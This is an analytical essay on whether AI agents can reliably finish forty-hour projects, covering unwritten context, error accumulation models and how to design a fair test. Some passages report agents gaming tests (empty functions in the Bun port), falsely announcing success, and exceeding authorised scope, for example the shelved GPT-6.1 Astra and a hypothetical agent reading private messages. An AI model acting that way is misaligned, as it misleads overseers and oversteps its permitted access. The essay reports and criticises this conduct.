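An agent with good judgement can still fail because it lacks a fact. Suppose the subscription company changed its billing system in March, and the new system records an expired bank card as a cancellation. The staff all know this, but nobody put it in the brief for the customer study. A new analyst who saw cancellations jump in March would probably ask a colleague and learn the reason within a minute. An agent that didn't ask could write a careful report on why customers were leaving, when the jump came only from the way the new system records expired cards.

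METR keeps unwritten context out of its tasks so that they are fair to both people and agents. It notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and other knowledge that people have but haven't written down. This is why it compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire or contractor, who would get less done in the same time than an established employee.

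### Five minutes for a maintainer, 81 for a contractor

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, reports a small experiment comparing how long the people who maintain a code repository and outside contractors spent on the same issues (requests to fix or change something). The issues were recent ones from one of METR's own repositories. The maintainers had resolved them as part of their normal work, and contractors from the pool METR uses to time its tasks then attempted some of them. Four issues have times for both groups.

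| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, and their version of the statistical change still wasn't good enough to use. If those ratios held for long projects, a forty-hour horizon would cover only 2.2 to 8 hours of an insider's work.

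But the extra time is similar in all four cases, averaging about 80 minutes. We would expect this if newcomers mostly need a fixed period to find their way around. If that were the only difference, a maintainer would still need nearly 39 hours for a project that took a contractor forty. The extra time probably does grow with the length of the project, though less than proportionally, because a week-long project involves more of the code than a five-minute fix and gives a newcomer more to learn. We can't estimate how fast it grows from four small issues. A large ratio between contractor and maintainer times is more plausible for short jobs, such as the 16-minute tasks that OpenAI's agents can do reliably, than for a week's work.

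Kwa and colleagues also gave the issues to three models of the time, including OpenAI's o1. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. In about 30 attempts, no model fully succeeded at the five-minute job of adding the comments. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what a particular program was, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase. These models are now old, but newer ones don't change the gap between maintainers and contractors, because it is a difference between people.

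### Never given, never looked for, or forgotten

An agent may lack a fact because nobody provided it, because the agent didn't look for it, or because the agent forgot it. These causes have different remedies, so this section discusses them separately.

The best-known evidence on unwritten knowledge comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen programmers worked on projects they had known for five years on average, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of tasks. Those tasks took 19% longer than the ones without AI. Becker and colleagues list unwritten knowledge as one of five likely reasons. One developer said the model didn't know about a "weird case of backwards compatibility" that required keeping a particular line, and that such knowledge is very hard to pass on.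 The slowdown also seemed larger on work the developers already knew well. But the evidence about unwritten knowledge comes mainly from the developers' own notes, and the researchers often asked targeted questions to explore their own hypotheses, so they can't rule out bias.

METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 developers, but the results can't show whether those tools cope better with unwritten knowledge. Returning developers worked 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, and both estimates are compatible with no effect. The recruits' measured gain was smaller even though their projects included smaller and younger ones, where there should be less history to know. This comparison is weak evidence because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

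Sometimes the fact is available and the agent doesn't look for it. The March billing change might be in an old email the agent could have opened. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that agents still struggled when they had to seek out information themselves. Half of the 32 failed o1 runs they examined ended because the agent gave up too early. Recovering unstated facts was also among the things newer agents did worst on the long office tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

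Agents forget because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long project, the agent's instructions and everything it has read and done eventually exceed that window. The scaffold can then replace old material with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. It can also have the agent keep notes in files, as Carlini's compiler agents did, or store the full record and search it when needed, which is called retrieval.

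Each method can lose a fact the agent later needs. Suppose the agent reads about the billing change on Monday, before it has any reason to think the change matters, and leaves it out of its summary. On Thursday the agent plots departures by month and sees the jump. Retrieval would find the email if the agent searched for "billing system", but nothing on the chart suggests that search. Repeated summaries make the loss more likely. If a minor detail has a 95% chance of being kept each time, it has only a 36% chance of remaining after twenty summaries.

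A person who spends a week on a project also changes in ways that notes don't capture. By Friday, an analyst knows which colleague exaggerates and which table is usually wrong, and acts on this without looking anything up. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and these normally stay fixed while it works, so on Friday the agent is the same model that started on Monday, with a folder of notes. It can use its notes and whatever is in its context window, but the week's practice hasn't made it better at the job. A company could retrain the model on the week's records, but one project provides few examples to learn from.

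It is hard to tell how often forgetting causes failures, because a low score on a long task doesn't show whether the agent forgot a fact or never took it in. Agents also did badly at keeping track of many items in OSWorld 2.0, which hints that forgetting contributes. A forty-hour project gives them far more chances to lose track.

### Knowing when to ask

Asking for a missing fact takes some skill. A worker has to notice the gap, judge whether they can find the answer themselves and, if they can't, ask for exactly what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. The instructions were complete until people removed or muddled several facts in each task. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another asks about schools in northern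 California but names schools in the south.

Agents can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question is about one of them. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with every fact supplied and then when it had to ask for the missing ones.

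| Model | Database, all facts | Database, must ask | Software, all facts | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The scores fall so far partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If a task had four gaps and the agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, which is close to its actual score. A client who commissions the work once should expect a success rate nearer 14%.

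The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked questions and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

An agent can't solve this by asking everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 ask questions but not look at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became apparent only once the work had begun. Asking about everything isn't a solution either, so they score questions with the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of questions that are relevant) and recall R (the share of gaps resolved):

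Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asked 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolved four of five gaps would have 80% recall but a score of 14.5%.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a small model to ask better questions, rewarding relevant ones and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks helped with software tasks too, which suggests that asking is a general skill that models can learn. But the training relied on a list of the gaps and their answers, which nobody has for a real open-ended project. The company may never have decided what counts as a lost customer, so even the right question would have no ready answer and people would need to discuss it.

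The test also makes guessing look worse than it usually is, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. In ordinary work, a sensible guess is often good enough. The results show that early-2026 models were bad at noticing gaps of this kind, but not how often such gaps ruin typical projects.

A wrong guess can do more damage on a bigger project. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that a missing requirement can affect the whole architecture of a program built from scratch, while in a repair it usually affects one patch. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 incomplete briefs for new software and scores their questions separately from the finished programs. The agents ask all their questions before they build anything, so the test leaves out gaps that only the work would reveal. *Don't Guess, Just Ask*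 (2026) uses three types of user to answer questions, which matters because real clients are less consistent than a stored list of answers. *ClarEval* (2026) penalises redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

### Is an answer a form of supervision?

Answering an agent's question changes what it does, so strictly speaking the answer is an intervention and the run isn't unsupervised. This seems harsh, since a good freelancer would have asked the same question. Nobody could reliably pass the HiL-Bench tasks without asking questions, so an agent's failure to pass them without help doesn't show that it is worse than a professional.

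Time horizons don't establish how much help is normal. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or only someone who needs none. It says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a person.

When an agent asks its client a question, what the client has to contribute seems to matter more than the fact that the agent asked. A client who explains that "quick" means under 25 seconds supplies a fact no worker could have known, while one who chooses between three research methods does part of the project. Choices like this were the most common reason Claude stopped in Anthropic's data. It would therefore be reasonable to report work done with factual answers separately from work done without them, and to count a client's choice of method as supervision in either case.

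### Would access to the company's files be enough?

Optimists can reply that most of this is an access problem. If an agent could read a company's messages, documents and code, it would find the email about the billing system, and it could search ten years of records faster than any new hire. Some evidence supports this. On HiL-Bench, models that had failed nearly every task passed most of them once they had the missing facts. In METR's 2025 trial, an AI tool found a helper function that the developer, an expert on the project, hadn't known about.

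But HiL-Bench supplied exactly the facts each task needed. A company's files also contain old plans, abandoned drafts and contradictions, and the agent has to work out which still apply. Trinh and colleagues found that confusing databases and irrelevant business information led agents to choose the wrong table or definition. In large codebases, the many cross-references led them to plausible but wrong solutions. The agents in Epoch's office tasks also fell short, even with the background information a new employee would have, though not always because they lacked information.

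AI companies should be among the easiest places to give agents access, yet Naam finds that the tasks agents reliably complete at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmarks imply. This is some evidence against the optimists, but it would be stronger if the companies had said how much of their internal discussion the agents could read.

Access also doesn't give an agent context that nobody wrote down. New employees pick up much of this context by working with people for a while, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent with a one-month horizon might eventually do the same. They chose one month as a milestone partly because new hires begin to be useful after about that long. A forty-hour horizon is only about a quarter of a month's work.

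## Do errors build up over a long run, and can agents recover?

An agent that has every fact it needs can still make a small mistake early in the week and base the rest of its work on it. A week-long project may involve thousands of actions, so even rare mistakes could make failure almost certain. The outcome depends largely on how many mistakes the agent notices and repairs.

### One mistake in a thousand

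In the simplest model, a project is a chain of n steps. The agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the project, so the chance of success is p^n. An agent that is 99.9% reliable at each of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 10,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and its chance of success rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

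Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find H, the number of steps an agent can complete with a given success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9% reliability, the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99%, 6,931. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. The same arithmetic can support optimism or pessimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

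Real steps aren't independent, so the 37% may be too high or too low. If an agent miscounts the lost customers on Monday, the mistake can lead to others and become harder to undo, so the agent may repair far fewer than nine errors in ten. But errors may also cluster in certain projects. Suppose the average is still one error per 1,000 steps, but half the projects average 0.2 and the other half 1.8. The agent then completes 82% of the first kind and 17% of the second, or 49% overall. Many wrong steps also do no harm if the agent notices them and moves on. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the leading human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

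### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human time. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% time horizon, T50, as its half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

If an agent's failure rate stays constant, a 50% chance of completing Monday's work means a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon, the length of project it can complete 80% of the time, is then 0.32 times its 50% horizon. To complete forty-hour projects 80% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 124 hours, or three working weeks. To complete them 99% of the time, it would need one of about 2,760 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

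Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Later measurements fit the constant-failure-rate model less well, because agents are less reliable on short tasks than it predicts. Under that model, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

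Agents do better on long tasks than Ord's formula predicts. Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so OpenAI's agents, which succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, should have succeeded on about 21% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They succeeded on 35%. Some of OpenAI's successes involved human help, but in METR's tests, too, success falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts.

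### Do agents get safer as they go?

One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, who may be better at correcting their mistakes. Because of these results, Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

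The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, and each fit better for seven of the models Hamilton tested. But the two curves give very different estimates for highly reliable work. The table uses Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours. The Weibull and logistic curves also match its measured 80% horizon, which requires a Weibull k of about 0.69.

| | Constant rate | Weibull | METR's logistic curve |
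|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Success on forty-hour tasks | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| 50% horizon needed for 80% success at forty hours | 124 hours | 206 hours | 206 hours |
| 50% horizon needed for 99% success at forty hours | 2,760 hours | 18,400 hours | 9,200 hours |

The last row extends the curves far beyond any data, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

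However, Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences between tasks can also produce a flatter curve, so the curve doesn't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task. But across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 2.7 hours, a ratio of 0.22, compared with 0.32 for an agent with the same half-life on every task. It also completes 32% of forty-hour tasks, while an agent with a half-life of 12 hours on every task completes 10%. Most of its successes on long tasks come from the half where its half-life is 64 hours. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

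Running an agent several times on the same task helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Agents find some tasks much harder than others of the same length, as GPT-5's results suggested.

Zhao also derives a test of whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it were, and the mix of easy and hard tasks were the same at every length, four runs of a two-hour task would all succeed as often as a single run of an eight-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row would then be a quarter of the horizon for one. Another preprint, by Merlet Echavarría and cited by Zhao, found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so repeated runs of a task have the same outcome even more often than a constant rate predicts.

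Zhao therefore finds no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results point to a failure rate that rises during a task. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The same pattern would also appear if difficulty grew faster than the time humans need. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation. But the basic objection doesn't depend on the paper's more elaborate results, and the unanimous runs suggest that many long runs fail because the agent reaches something it can't do, rather than because it makes an unlucky mistake.

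### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues studied slips directly by giving models a task that needs no planning or knowledge. Each model had a list of five-letter words, all paired with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

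The models also got worse as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With a correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at that point, so the length of the text wasn't their main problem. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern of its own mistakes.

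Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness, even when all their previous answers were wrong. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. In the simple model, GPT-5's result means about one error in 9,750 steps. But GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was only two to four hours, so slips on trivial steps probably don't explain most of its failures there.

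Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a model can recover from an error in a running count. A small model, Qwen3-8B, kept the count as it processed a list of records with its reasoning switched off. Partway through, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

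Extra text can also cause errors. Adding irrelevant paragraphs between records made the count wrong in all 20 runs, though it was never wrong without them. When Serval repeated the task's rules before each record, the model began making mistakes in recognising duplicates within 25 steps. These results come from a small model without reasoning, and current agents may not have the same weakness.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that failure rates accelerate during a run. However, it gives an average reliability of 61% per step and a projected success rate of 42% over eight steps. Since 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, the projections need explanation before anyone relies on them.

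### Running a shop

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests long runs in a more realistic setting, a simulated vending-machine business. Each job is simple, but agents often performed worse as the run went on. According to *AutoVend* (2026), the successor Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and has an Arena version in which agents compete. Other successors involve a supermarket or several online stores with a shared warehouse.

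A shop is useful for studying recovery because a bad order can affect stock and cash long afterwards. But the final bank balance doesn't show whether an agent lost money through one bad decision or hundreds of small ones, so *AutoVend* also tracks how performance changes over time. Success at running a shop would count mainly towards the weaker readings of the limit, because the agent chooses its methods but the measure of success is fixed.

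Current models can recover from errors well enough to complete some very long runs. For example, GPT-6 Astra has broken into AISI's simulated network, though an agent there can usually see whether an action worked.

Agents do worse when the visible symptom doesn't point to the fault. In a November 2026 test by the news site VentureBeat, described in Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, four models had three attempts each at repairing five problems in a real program of about 8,400 lines. All four repaired the simplest bug every time. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 9. No model solved the hardest problem, in which two bugs hid each other's effects. An agent that repairs one such bug may see no improvement and undo the repair.

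### How long runs go wrong

Some agents stop too early and so lose any chance to fix their work. They may give up, as o1 did in half of the failed runs that METR examined, or announce success when the work is incomplete.

An agent can also build on a wrong assumption, as Astra did when it treated the effects of its own token limit as a finding about other models. Such errors are hard to catch by checking one step at a time. If an analyst starts with the wrong definition of a lost customer, the report can be useless even if every later calculation is correct.

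Agents once commonly repeated fixes that had already failed. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, and found that o1 was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the same action. Both models are now old, but this problem, at least, seems to be one that better models can avoid.

Gaming the check is different because the agent's work passes, as with the empty functions in the Bun port. More attempts don't solve this. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of honestly solving a problem and a 5% chance of fooling the test. If the agent keeps trying until it passes, a third of its passes will be false. On a harder problem, with a 1% chance of an honest solution and the same 5% chance of fooling the test, five-sixths of its passes will be false.

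### What the remedies cost

Checkpoints divide a project into stages, so an agent can redo a failed stage instead of restarting the whole project. Suppose a forty-hour project has ten equal stages, and an agent has a half-life of 16 hours. It completes each stage 84% of the time and all ten 18% of the time. If a reliable test follows every stage and the agent can redo each one once, its chance of finishing rises to 77%, with about 16% more work. If it could instead attempt the whole project up to three times, its chance would be only 44%.

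This assumes that a second attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the agent would fail half of the failed stages every time, retries could not raise its chance above 44%. Checkpoints also need a test for each stage, which is easier to write for a compiler than for the customer study.

An agent can also restart from a checkpoint with a shorter history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the harm from past mistakes in models without reasoning. However, the agent may lose a fact it needs later. Storing important facts outside the model can help, but Serval's reminders came from a program that already had the correct count, whereas an agent's own notes may preserve its errors.

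A separate critic can look for mistakes that the agent misses, as in the set-up for the freelance projects, but it uses extra tokens and can raise false alarms. In the thousand-step project, a critic that leads the agent to repair nine errors in ten leaves 0.1 errors on average. If the critic also objects to 2% of the correct steps, the agent makes about 20 needless repairs. If each of those has a 1% chance of breaking something, they add 0.2 errors on average, and the chance of success falls from 90% to about 74%. A second critic would help only if it caught different mistakes. Asking a model to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem in Sinha and colleagues' experiments either.

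Running several attempts in parallel multiplies the cost and requires a way to choose among the results. Sinha and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts and gained little. Where tests can identify a good result, the cost of each success depends on the price of an attempt and how often attempts succeed. In VentureBeat's test, each successful repair cost $8.90 with Fable 5.2, $3.22 with Opus 5.5 and 25 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which succeeded only four times. Raising Opus's limit from 70 to 100 actions per attempt increased its successes from nine to ten and its total cost from about $29 to $33.

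Large companies can afford many attempts. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at public prices, and the heaviest-spending tenth used about $23,000 worth. These figures cover all the agents' work, not just repeated attempts.

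## What demonstration would show that the limit has been crossed?

A company that can pay for many attempts can almost guarantee one success. An agent that completes 5% of week-long projects has a 99.4% chance of completing at least one in a hundred, and the company can publish that one. On the weakest reading of the limit, a single unsupervised success on a checkable forty-hour task is enough to cross it. The strong reading requires reliable success on ordinary projects, so it needs a larger test with rules fixed before results come in. Suppose an independent tester runs one and includes the customer study among the projects.

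### Choosing and timing the projects

The tester should draw projects at random from work that clients already want done, such as every job above a certain price on a freelance marketplace in one month. Developers who choose their own project can choose one that suits agents, such as the Bun port with its large test suite. A random draw would include such projects only in proportion to how often clients commission them.

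Too many exclusions can make a random draw unrepresentative. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work, ruled out 21 of them in advance and ended up with projects from 23. They had sensible reasons, but an agent's score on the remaining projects is weak evidence of how well it would do the work they left out. The tester should publish the exclusion rules before the draw and report how many projects each one removes.

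Fresh projects also keep known solutions out of the test. If a client commissions a job this month, nobody has done it yet, so its solution can't be online. Existing C compilers, by contrast, are public, so a model asked to write one may have seen several during training. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private and blocks websites that host the original work, but Brand and Burnham point out that archives and other sites may carry copies. They also found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened.

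At least two professionals from the right field should do each project, with the same brief and files as the agent. Timing both of them helps prevent the tester from mistaking a short job for a long one, which can happen when the only person timed has to learn the tools first. The tester might count a project as week-long if the geometric mean of the professionals' times is between 30 and 60 hours. The tester has to set that range in advance, because changing it later could exclude projects that the agent failed.

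### Running the agent

Once the client has written the brief, nobody should change it. Otherwise a tester who sees an agent study the wrong customers could add a definition of the right ones to the brief and start again. The second run would look unsupervised, although it began with a human correction. The tester should freeze the scaffold for the same reason. Comparing the professionals' work gives a rough check on whether the brief is open-ended. If they independently chose nearly the same goal and method, the brief probably left little to decide.

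The tester also needs a log of everything people do between the brief and the delivery, including restarts and repairs to crashed machines. Copying the agent's files as soon as the run ends would reveal any repairs people make before release. If professionals may ask the client factual questions, the agent should be allowed to do the same, in runs that the tester reports separately.

An agent should count as having completed a project only if it stayed within its authorised bounds. The brief should say which accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend and whom it may contact. If an agent reads employees' private messages to find out why customers left, it has failed, even if its report is excellent. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves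 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Milder cases may be more common. thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra frequently goes beyond what the user wanted. The finished work may not reveal a breach, so someone also has to check the agent's log.

### Judging the work

The client should receive the agent's work and a professional's without knowing which is which, and say whether they would accept and pay for each. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index aren't blind, because they see the professional's work as the reference and the agent's as the alternative. Knowing that an AI did the work could make a judge harsher or more forgiving. Style and file formats may still reveal which work is the agent's, so the tester should ask clients to guess, and treat the test as unblinded if they are usually right.

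Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how GDPval and the Remote Labor Index get their experts to think like a paying customer instead of judging by appearances. A client who needs the work has a stronger reason than these experts to look closely. Judges also need enough time. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each project, which is less than 1% of the time a forty-hour project takes. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

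A machine grader would be cheaper, but it might be too lenient. If p is the agent's real success rate, and a grader passes all the good work and a share f of the bad work, the measured success rate is

q = p + f(1 − p)

The Center for AI Safety's results for GPT-5.5 imply that its automated judge passed at least 12% of failed projects (f ≥ 12%). If f were 12%, an agent that really completed 44% of projects would appear to complete about 51%.

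Some faults appear only when people use the work. The Bun port passed every test before the team found 19 faults in it. Where possible, the client should therefore use both the agent's version and the professional's for about six weeks, then judge again whether each is acceptable. The professional's version needs the same trial because people's work also turns out to have faults. Six weeks is too short to show whether the customer study's advice kept more customers, but the company may well discover by then that the report counted the wrong customers.

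Finally, the tester should publish every attempt, including abandoned runs and any that seem invalid. Leaving out even a few can change a comparison. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that had involved a fallback model. If Fable had averaged 60 on its 113 tasks, its average on all 122 could have been anywhere from 56 to 63.

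Costs should include failed runs and the time people spend writing briefs and checking results. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings, which they call autoflation, leaves much of this out. For each project, it takes the price of the cheapest acceptable version, whether from a professional or from any of the agents tested:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable prices) / (sum of the professionals' prices)

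If ten agents attempt a $200 job at $10 each and one succeeds, the formula uses a price of $10. A client who didn't know which agent would succeed might have spent $100 and then had to check ten results.

### How many projects?

If an agent completes all n projects, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its real success rate is

L = 0.05^(1/n)

Five successes in a row give a lower bound of 55% on an agent's success rate, while four give only 47%. Raising the bound above 80% requires 14 in a row. An agent with a real success rate of 50% would complete five out of five only about 3% of the time, so a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that an agent's real rate is above 50%.

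A single failure makes a large difference in a test this small. It lowers the bound from 55% to 34% with five projects, and from 81% to 70% with 14. When k projects fail, L is the solution of

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) (1 − L)^i L^(n−i) = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i projects from n. The table shows how many projects the test needs, for a given number of failures, to keep the lower bound above 50% or 80%.

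| Failures | Projects needed for 50% | Projects needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 | 11 | 30 |
| 3 | 13 | 37 |
| 5 | 18 | 50 |

Small tests also fail good agents. An agent that completes 90% of projects would complete 14 in a row only 23% of the time. A test of 100 projects that allows 13 failures is just as strict about the 80% standard, and this agent would pass it 88% of the time. For the 50% standard, a test of 18 projects that allows five failures would pass an agent with a true success rate of 80% about 87% of the time.

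The tester has to fix the number of projects and attempts in advance. If a company tried 20 batches of five projects with an agent that succeeded half the time, it would have a 47% chance of at least one perfect batch. Running the same project five times is also no substitute for running five different projects, because agents tend to get the same result each time they attempt a given project.

Projects from the same client also provide less information than unrelated ones. If the tester takes m projects from each client, and r is the correlation between results for the same client, n projects are worth about

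n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With five projects from each of ten clients and a correlation of 0.3, the 50 projects are worth about 23. It is therefore better to take one project from each of many clients.

Demonstrating high reliability takes much larger samples. Marcus objects that there are no data on time horizons at 95% or 99% success. Showing that an agent's success rate is above 95% would take 59 successes in a row, and 99% would take 299. Similarly, 50 runs in which an agent stayed within its authorised bounds would still be consistent with a breach rate of nearly 6%, which many clients would find unacceptable.

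Most of the cost would be for people's time. At $150 an hour, two professionals working forty hours on each of 50 projects would cost $600,000, while the agent would cost $7,500 at the limit of $150 per project that CAIS set for Fable 5. The test would take at least two months, including the six weeks of use. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by almost half in that time, so newer agents might pass a test that an older one had just failed. A pass would still show that agents could do the work.

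### What would the existing yardsticks settle?

A 50% time horizon above forty hours would show that agents succeed half the time on long, mostly checkable technical tasks. The figure that Faisal reports is already about that long, but a point estimate isn't enough. If METR's next estimate were proportionally as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee discusses, it would have to reach 96 hours for the lower end of its interval to reach forty. Even that wouldn't settle the strong reading, because the time horizon provides little evidence about work that people have to judge.

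An automation rate above 50% on the Remote Labor Index would be evidence about work that people judge. However, roughly 200 of its 240 projects take people less than forty hours, so an agent could complete more than half without finishing a single week-long project. The 40 or so longer projects are a better test. An agent would have to complete 26 of 40 to put the lower bound on its completion rate above 50%, and 37 of 40 to put it above 80%. Even these results would not satisfy the strong reading, because the briefs are complete and the agent can't talk to the client.

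Epoch AI's office tasks come closer to such a demonstration, since they are real work and an employer sets the standard. But even a perfect result on all 11 tasks in Epoch's October test would put the lower bound on the success rate at only 76%, and many of the tasks would take a person less than a week. A high score on an index of general capability can't replace a test on real work, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index but fell short in Hong's test.

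A bet or forecasting question can settle whether the limit has been crossed, as its rules define it. In 2010, Lee made a bet with his friend Ryan Avent about autonomous vehicles, and he won when it came due in March 2026. A bet on week-long projects would need rules that both sides could still apply years later, after the models and tests had changed.

METR's chart would be a simple basis for the bet, but it can change even when the models don't. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the answer to "Has GPT-5 passed three hours?" would have changed from no to yes. METR also warns that it may measure a new model some time after release or not at all, so a question with a deadline could resolve as no even though a capable model already existed. The rules should specify the version of the test and what happens if METR stops publishing it.

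For the strong reading, the question could resolve as yes if, by a given date, one named version of an agent completes at least 45 of 50 week-long projects under the tester's rules. If nobody runs the test, the question should be void, because the lack of a test is not evidence of what agents can or can't do. The question should also name someone outside the AI companies to rule on disputes, such as whether a client's answer was a fact or a choice of method.

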